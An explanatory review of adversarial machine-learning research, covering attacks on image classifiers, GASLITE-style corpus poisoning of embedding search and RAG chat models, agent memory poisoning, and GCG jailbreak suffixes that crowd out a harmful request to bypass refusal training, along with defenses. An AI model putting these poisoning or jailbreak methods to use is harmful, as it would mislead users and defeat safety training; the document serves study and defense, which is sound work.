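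The same problem affects every measurement of robustness. Researchers usually report the share of inputs on which an attack fails, but an attack can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the allowed limit or because the search missed one. If 60 out of 100 images have an adversarial example within the limit and an attack finds 45 of them, the model appears 55% robust when the true figure is 40%. A stronger attack could lower the measured figure, but not below 40%.

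In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2021) looked for such an attack on image classifiers. They studied white-box attacks that try to make the classifier choose one particular class and may change each color value by at most ε. They started from Auto-PGD, a leading version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes, and found two weaknesses in how researchers used it.

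The first involves the loss, which the attacker minimizes. A classifier gives each class i a score Zᵢ and picks the class with the highest score. One common loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, Z_t. Of the other classes' scores, minimizing this loss pushes down only the highest, and another class may then replace it as the highest. In one example, classes 8 and 9 alternated as the highest-scoring class, and the target, class 7, never had the highest score. Against one defended model, the prediction returned to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images, for at least one value of ε.

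Lin and colleagues replaced this with a loss that compares the target with every class:

L_class = Σ max(0, Zᵢ + δ − Z_t)

The tiny constant δ breaks ties. Each class that scores above the target adds the difference between their scores to the new loss, and classes below the target add nothing. If the target scores 2 and the others score 5, 4.9 and 1, the older loss is 3 and pushes down only the class with 5. The new loss is 3 + 2.9 = 5.9 and pushes down both classes that are ahead of the target.

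The second weakness is that bringing the image back within the limit after each step may undo the progress that the step just made. Constrained gradient descent puts the limit into the loss instead. For each color value, let o be the amount by which the altered image exceeds the allowed range, or 0 if it stays inside. The attacker then minimizes

w · L_class + (1 − w) · Σ o²

The image can exceed the limit during the search, but with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. The algorithm gradually tightens a threshold around the allowed range and halves w whenever the image is beyond that threshold, which puts less emphasis on fooling the model and more on returning to the allowed range. An attack counts as successful only if the image still fools the model after the program rounds it to valid color values and cuts off any remaining excess.

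The team tested the attack on seven adversarially trained models for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, and two for ImageNet, which has larger ones. It succeeded 0.9 to 4.2% more often than the best earlier attacks on CIFAR10 and 8.6 to 13.6% more often on ImageNet, and took 11 to 19% less time. These gains are relative, so a 10% higher success rate would mean 110 adversarial examples where the older attack found 100.

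Most of the larger gains came from the new loss. Auto-PGD with that loss found up to 12.3% more adversarial examples than with older losses, while the new treatment of the distance limit added only 0.3 to 1.3% on average. The comparison also slightly favors the new attack, because the team tuned its starting threshold for each defended model, and Auto-PGD needs no such tuning.

Even the new attack, constrained gradient descent, missed some vulnerable images. In sets of 10,000 attempts against one CIFAR10 model, each version of Auto-PGD found between 142 and 198 adversarial examples that the new attack did not. Someone evaluating a defense should therefore run several attacks and count an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

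### Measuring the mistakes that an attacker wants

Even with a strong attack, researchers can measure the wrong kind of robustness. They usually test whether an attacker can cause any error (untargeted robustness) or one particular error (targeted robustness). In *Group-based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) point out that many attackers want something in between. A student who wants to open a gradebook can impersonate any teacher or teaching assistant, but impersonating another student is useless. Someone trying to make a self-driving car brake suddenly could make it misread a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, a no-entry sign or a much lower limit.

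Suppose that the student has ten acceptable targets and a 5% chance of impersonating each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A test that picks one target at random would rate the system 95% robust, although this attacker gets in 40% of the time if the chances of impersonating each teacher are independent. They probably aren't, since a face that can pass for one teacher may also pass for a similar-looking one. Depending on how much the successes overlap, the attacker's true success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Untargeted robustness makes this system look worse than it is, because it also counts impersonations of other students.

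Lin and colleagues define group-based robustness as the probability that the attacker fails to achieve any acceptable outcome. Each outcome is a set of source-target pairs, and the attacker must achieve every pair in the set. For the gradebook, each set contains one pair, a student and a staff member. The definition also covers a bank vault that opens only when the system recognizes three different employees. The burglars must complete all three impersonations, so testing one face at a time can't measure the risk. In the team's experiments, some models that looked similar under the usual measures differed greatly under this one.

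The obvious way to compute the measure is to attack every acceptable target separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of targets. The team designed two loss functions that target the whole group at once. Attacks using them found about as many adversarial examples as the exhaustive method, while reducing computation by a factor of up to the number of targets. Attacking one randomly chosen target is equally fast, but attacks using the new losses succeeded up to 15 times as often.

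In the vault scenario, the team first estimated how likely each burglar was to pass for each employee, then tried only the most promising pairs. This required up to 99% fewer attempts than picking pairs at random. Making fewer attempts matters to real burglars as well as to researchers, because a bank may raise the alarm after a few failures.

Knowing which mistakes matter also helps the defender. The team changed adversarial training to focus on the impersonations that would open the vault. This raised group-based robustness to as much as 3.52 times that of existing defenses, with similar accuracy on unaltered faces. Since robustness can't exceed 100%, the existing defense in that best case must have stopped the burglars at most about 28% of the time.

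## Attacks on text search and chat models

In the attacks described so far, an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. Attacks on search engines, which rank texts, aim to make a text rank higher than it should. GASLITE, which Ben-Tov and Sharif presented at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2025, does this through corpus poisoning, in which the attacker adds a few crafted texts to the collection being searched without changing the model. Adding texts is often easy because many systems search material that anyone can contribute to, such as Wikipedia, Reddit comments or public software documentation.

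The attack can also affect chat models that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and puts them in the model's prompt. A crafted passage that ranks high can then influence the answer even if the user never sees the passage.

### How a crafted passage reaches the top

In embedding search, a model converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system converts each query in the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Some systems measure similarity with the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Others use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions matter.

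An attacker who wants to reach people asking about Harry Potter doesn't know exactly what they will type, but can collect or generate a sample Q of likely queries. If E stands for the embedding, the average similarity between a passage p and those queries is

(1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(p) = [(1/|Q|) Σ E(q)] · E(p)

The right-hand side has only one target, the average of the query embeddings, however many queries there are. The attacker therefore looks for a text whose embedding is as similar as possible to that average, and can do this without reading the collection.

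Most of the models in the study use 768 numbers per text, but two are enough to show why this works. Suppose query A has the embedding (1, 0) and query B has (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4), which becomes about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1.

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product with A | Dot product with B | Cosine similarity with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer to A | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 and 0 |
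| Ordinary answer to B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 and 0.80 |
| Crafted | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 and 0.89 |
| Crafted, vector twice as long | (1.79, 0.89) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.89 and 0.89 |

The crafted passage ranks first for both queries, even though each ordinary passage answers one of them. Doubling the length of the crafted passage's vector doubles its dot products with the queries but leaves its cosine similarities unchanged.

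The method works less well when the queries have little in common. If B were (0, 1), a passage halfway between the two queries would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each and would rank below an ordinary passage for both. Under the dot product, though, a vector twice as long would score 1.41 with each query and again rank above the ordinary passage.

Finding a text with the desired embedding is hard. GASLITE keeps the attacker's message fixed and adds a string of 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the model's gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, calculates the exact similarity each would give, and keeps the best. The result is usually gibberish with a recognizable theme. One string for Harry Potter queries includes the words "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy". An attacker who can insert several passages sorts the sample queries into clusters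 and writes one passage for each.

### How well it worked

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. They began with the easiest case, where the attacker knows the exact query and inserts one passage to match it. The crafted passage ranked first for all 50 queries on every model. The attacker's message alone never reached the top ten. Adding the query's own words to the message, an old trick for manipulating search engines, got it into the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries, depending on the model.

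Real attackers seldom know the exact query, so the main test used queries about eight concepts, including Harry Potter. The attacker saw half of the queries about a concept, and the team measured success on the other half. When the attacker added ten crafted passages, about one for every million in the collection, at least one reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, on average, in six of the nine models. In both versions of a model called Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten every time.

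Queries on a wide range of unrelated subjects were much harder to attack. The attacker optimized against 25,000 such queries, and the team tested the result on about 7,000 others. A single passage never reached the top ten. With 100 passages, the attack reached the top ten for 5% to 20% of queries on most models.

To check whether low scores reflected robust models or a weak attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how often a passage would appear if its embedding exactly matched the average of the queries. In the concept test, GASLITE achieved most of that success rate on every model. The differences in scores therefore seem to come mainly from the models, although a passage that exactly matches the average isn't necessarily the best possible attack.

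The team then reused ten of the Harry Potter passages against OpenWebUI, a popular chat application with built-in search. They loaded all seven books, inserted the crafted passages at random places in the first, and asked 20 questions about how the books present Harry. The application splits books into chunks before searching them, which often mixed crafted text with the original. For 65% of the questions, it still included a crafted passage among the three it gave the chat model, compared with 5% when the team inserted only the plain negative text. The answers turned negative toward Harry for 35% of the questions, compared with none for the plain text.

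These figures represent 13 and 7 of 20 questions, so the true rates could be quite different. Seven books are also a far smaller collection than MS MARCO, so the ten passages had fewer others to outrank. The result is still informative because the team had written the passages for other people's queries and a different collection. It also shows that a passage can reach the prompt without controlling the answer.

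A second case study added competition from other passages in the collection. The team invented a phone brand and boasted in its advertisement that the phone deletes its owner's most important photos. Ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached the top ten results for held-out questions about buying a phone, but ten optimized versions did for 76% of the questions. The collection's roughly 115,000 passages mentioning the iPhone or related keywords reached the top ten for 75%.

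### Why some search models are easier to fool

Ben-Tov and Sharif link vulnerability to three factors. Models that use the dot product were easier to attack, and the crafted passages had much longer vectors than ordinary ones, as the last row of the table suggests. Earlier researchers often tested attacks on Contriever, which uses the dot product, so their results may have made search models in general look more vulnerable than they are.

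Among models that use cosine similarity, the arrangement of the embeddings seemed to affect how easy a model was to attack. In some models, even two random texts have fairly similar embeddings because all the embeddings crowd into one part of the space, a property called anisotropy. If the queries about a concept are also crowded together, one passage can be close to many of them. E5, which is anisotropic, was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, whose embeddings are more evenly spread.

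The third factor is the variety of the targeted queries. The evidence for it is better than for the other two because the team varied it directly, testing single queries, concepts and broad sets. The evidence for the other two is only a correlation across nine models, which also differ in design and training data. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of cause to later work, but suggest that developers could try training models to spread their embeddings more evenly.

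### Attacks without the model's weights

GASLITE needs white-box access to the embedding model, which limits what it shows about commercial services that keep their weights private. In *TROPT*, a software framework for this kind of text optimization, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) attacked an OpenAI embedding model without access to its weights, using a search method that needs the returned embeddings but no gradients. They again inserted ten passages about Harry Potter into a collection of about eight million. On this model and on the open E5 model, the passages reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of 62 unseen queries. This was a small test on one concept, but it means keeping a model's weights secret isn't enough to protect it.

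An attacker still has to know which model to query. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), researchers tried to poison a collection of 156,777 technical documents from a network security vendor. Poisoned documents optimized for general security collections with a different embedding model never appeared in the search results. Once the researchers used the right embedding model and adapted the documents to the vendor's collection, the poisoned documents ranked first or second in all three scenarios. The failed attempt had both the wrong model and the wrong style of text, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The researchers suggest that defenders use less common embedding models and combine embedding search with other kinds of search.

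Newer models are still vulnerable. In the GASLITE paper, Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three, two of them built on large language models. Single-query attacks always succeeded, and only one of the three was slightly more robust than average when the attacker targeted a concept. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports that robustness to poisoning still varied substantially with the model, the collection and the number of inserted documents.

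### Keeping crafted passages out

The GASLITE paper tested filters that look for unnatural text or unusually long vectors. These caught the original attack passages, but adaptive attacks could weaken both kinds of filter. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) similarly found that lightweight filters alone did not stop its own poisoning attack. The best protection came from combining defenses in the search stage with defenses that limit how much any one passage can influence the chat model.

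*TriShieldRAG* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with filters that look for outliers among the embeddings. Attackers can give texts with no shared meaning nearly identical embeddings, so closeness doesn't prove that a passage is relevant. Other defenses, such as *ProGRank* (2026), reorder the search results to push poisoned passages down, but *ProGRank*'s review of earlier work warns that adaptive poisoning can degrade many defenses. A defense must also leave ordinary search working, so *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) measures both the drop in attack success and the loss of useful results.

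An attack can do more damage when an AI agent saves what it reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a crafted document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Some services also store answers and reuse them for similar questions. According to *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026), crafted entries in such a store can affect other users. In both cases, removing the original document may not stop the harm.

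### How a suffix overrides a refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker can often get around this training by adding a machine-optimized string, called a jailbreak suffix, to the end of the request. Their method, GCG, builds on HotFlip, a 2018 technique that uses gradients to choose which piece of a text to replace. GCG uses this technique to make a chat model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. GASLITE, which also builds on HotFlip, uses it to move an embedding toward a target.

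Some of these suffixes work on only a few requests, while others also work on many that the attacker never used to optimize them. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how GCG suffixes work and why some are much more universal than others.

A chat model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information to each token from the tokens before it. The suffix sits just before a few fixed formatting tokens that end the prompt and mark where the model's answer begins. The model starts its answer from the information those formatting tokens have received.

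To test whether this position mattered, the team blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the last tokens, and the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This is better evidence than observing that the last tokens attend to the suffix, since a model may attend to something that doesn't affect its answer. The team calls the mechanism shallow because it depends on this last step before the answer begins.

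They then measured how strongly a suffix controls that step, using a dominance score. The score measures how much of the information the last tokens receive through attention comes from the suffix rather than the rest of the prompt. GCG suffixes had unusually high scores. A larger contribution from the suffix leaves less from the harmful request, so the model begins its answer with little information about what it should refuse.

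Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to be more universal, meaning they worked on more requests. This makes sense, because the content of a request matters less when the suffix crowds it out.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Attention Slipping* (2025) tracked GCG suffixes during optimization on four models. In Google's Gemma2-9B, the median of the paper's measure of attention to the harmful request fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared several kinds of jailbreak and found evidence that the effective ones noticeably reduce how harmful a prompt appears to the model. That fits the crowding-out explanation, but a jailbreak could also make a request seem harmless without drawing attention away from it.

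### Weakening the suffix's influence

If a successful suffix works by dominating the information that reaches the last tokens, a defender can weaken its influence there without changing anything else. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested such a defense, and it at least halved attack success with little loss of the model's usefulness. It needs only one model, unlike Sharif's earlier defense, n-ML, in which several classifiers vote.

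Some attacks still get through, so a service would also need to limit repeated attempts. Success against existing suffixes does not show that the defense would stop an attack designed to evade it. The results also come from small, open models and may not apply to large commercial ones.

A separate study, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026), supports the general idea. The researchers found that suffix tokens tend to draw a disproportionate share of attention from the tokens after them. Reducing the influence of the suffix tokens cut attack success by up to 84%, and the pattern held for several models and several ways of making suffixes. The researchers used their own method to reduce that influence, so they did not directly test the 2025 defense.

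The same finding can also help attackers make suffixes more universal, by as much as five times in some of the 2025 tests. In 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif found no consistent gain on a newer model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In the same tests, a hand-written jailbreak prompt with no optimized text scored 72% on a measure of jailbreak success, compared with 2% for requests without a jailbreak. A defense designed for optimized suffixes may do little against such a prompt.
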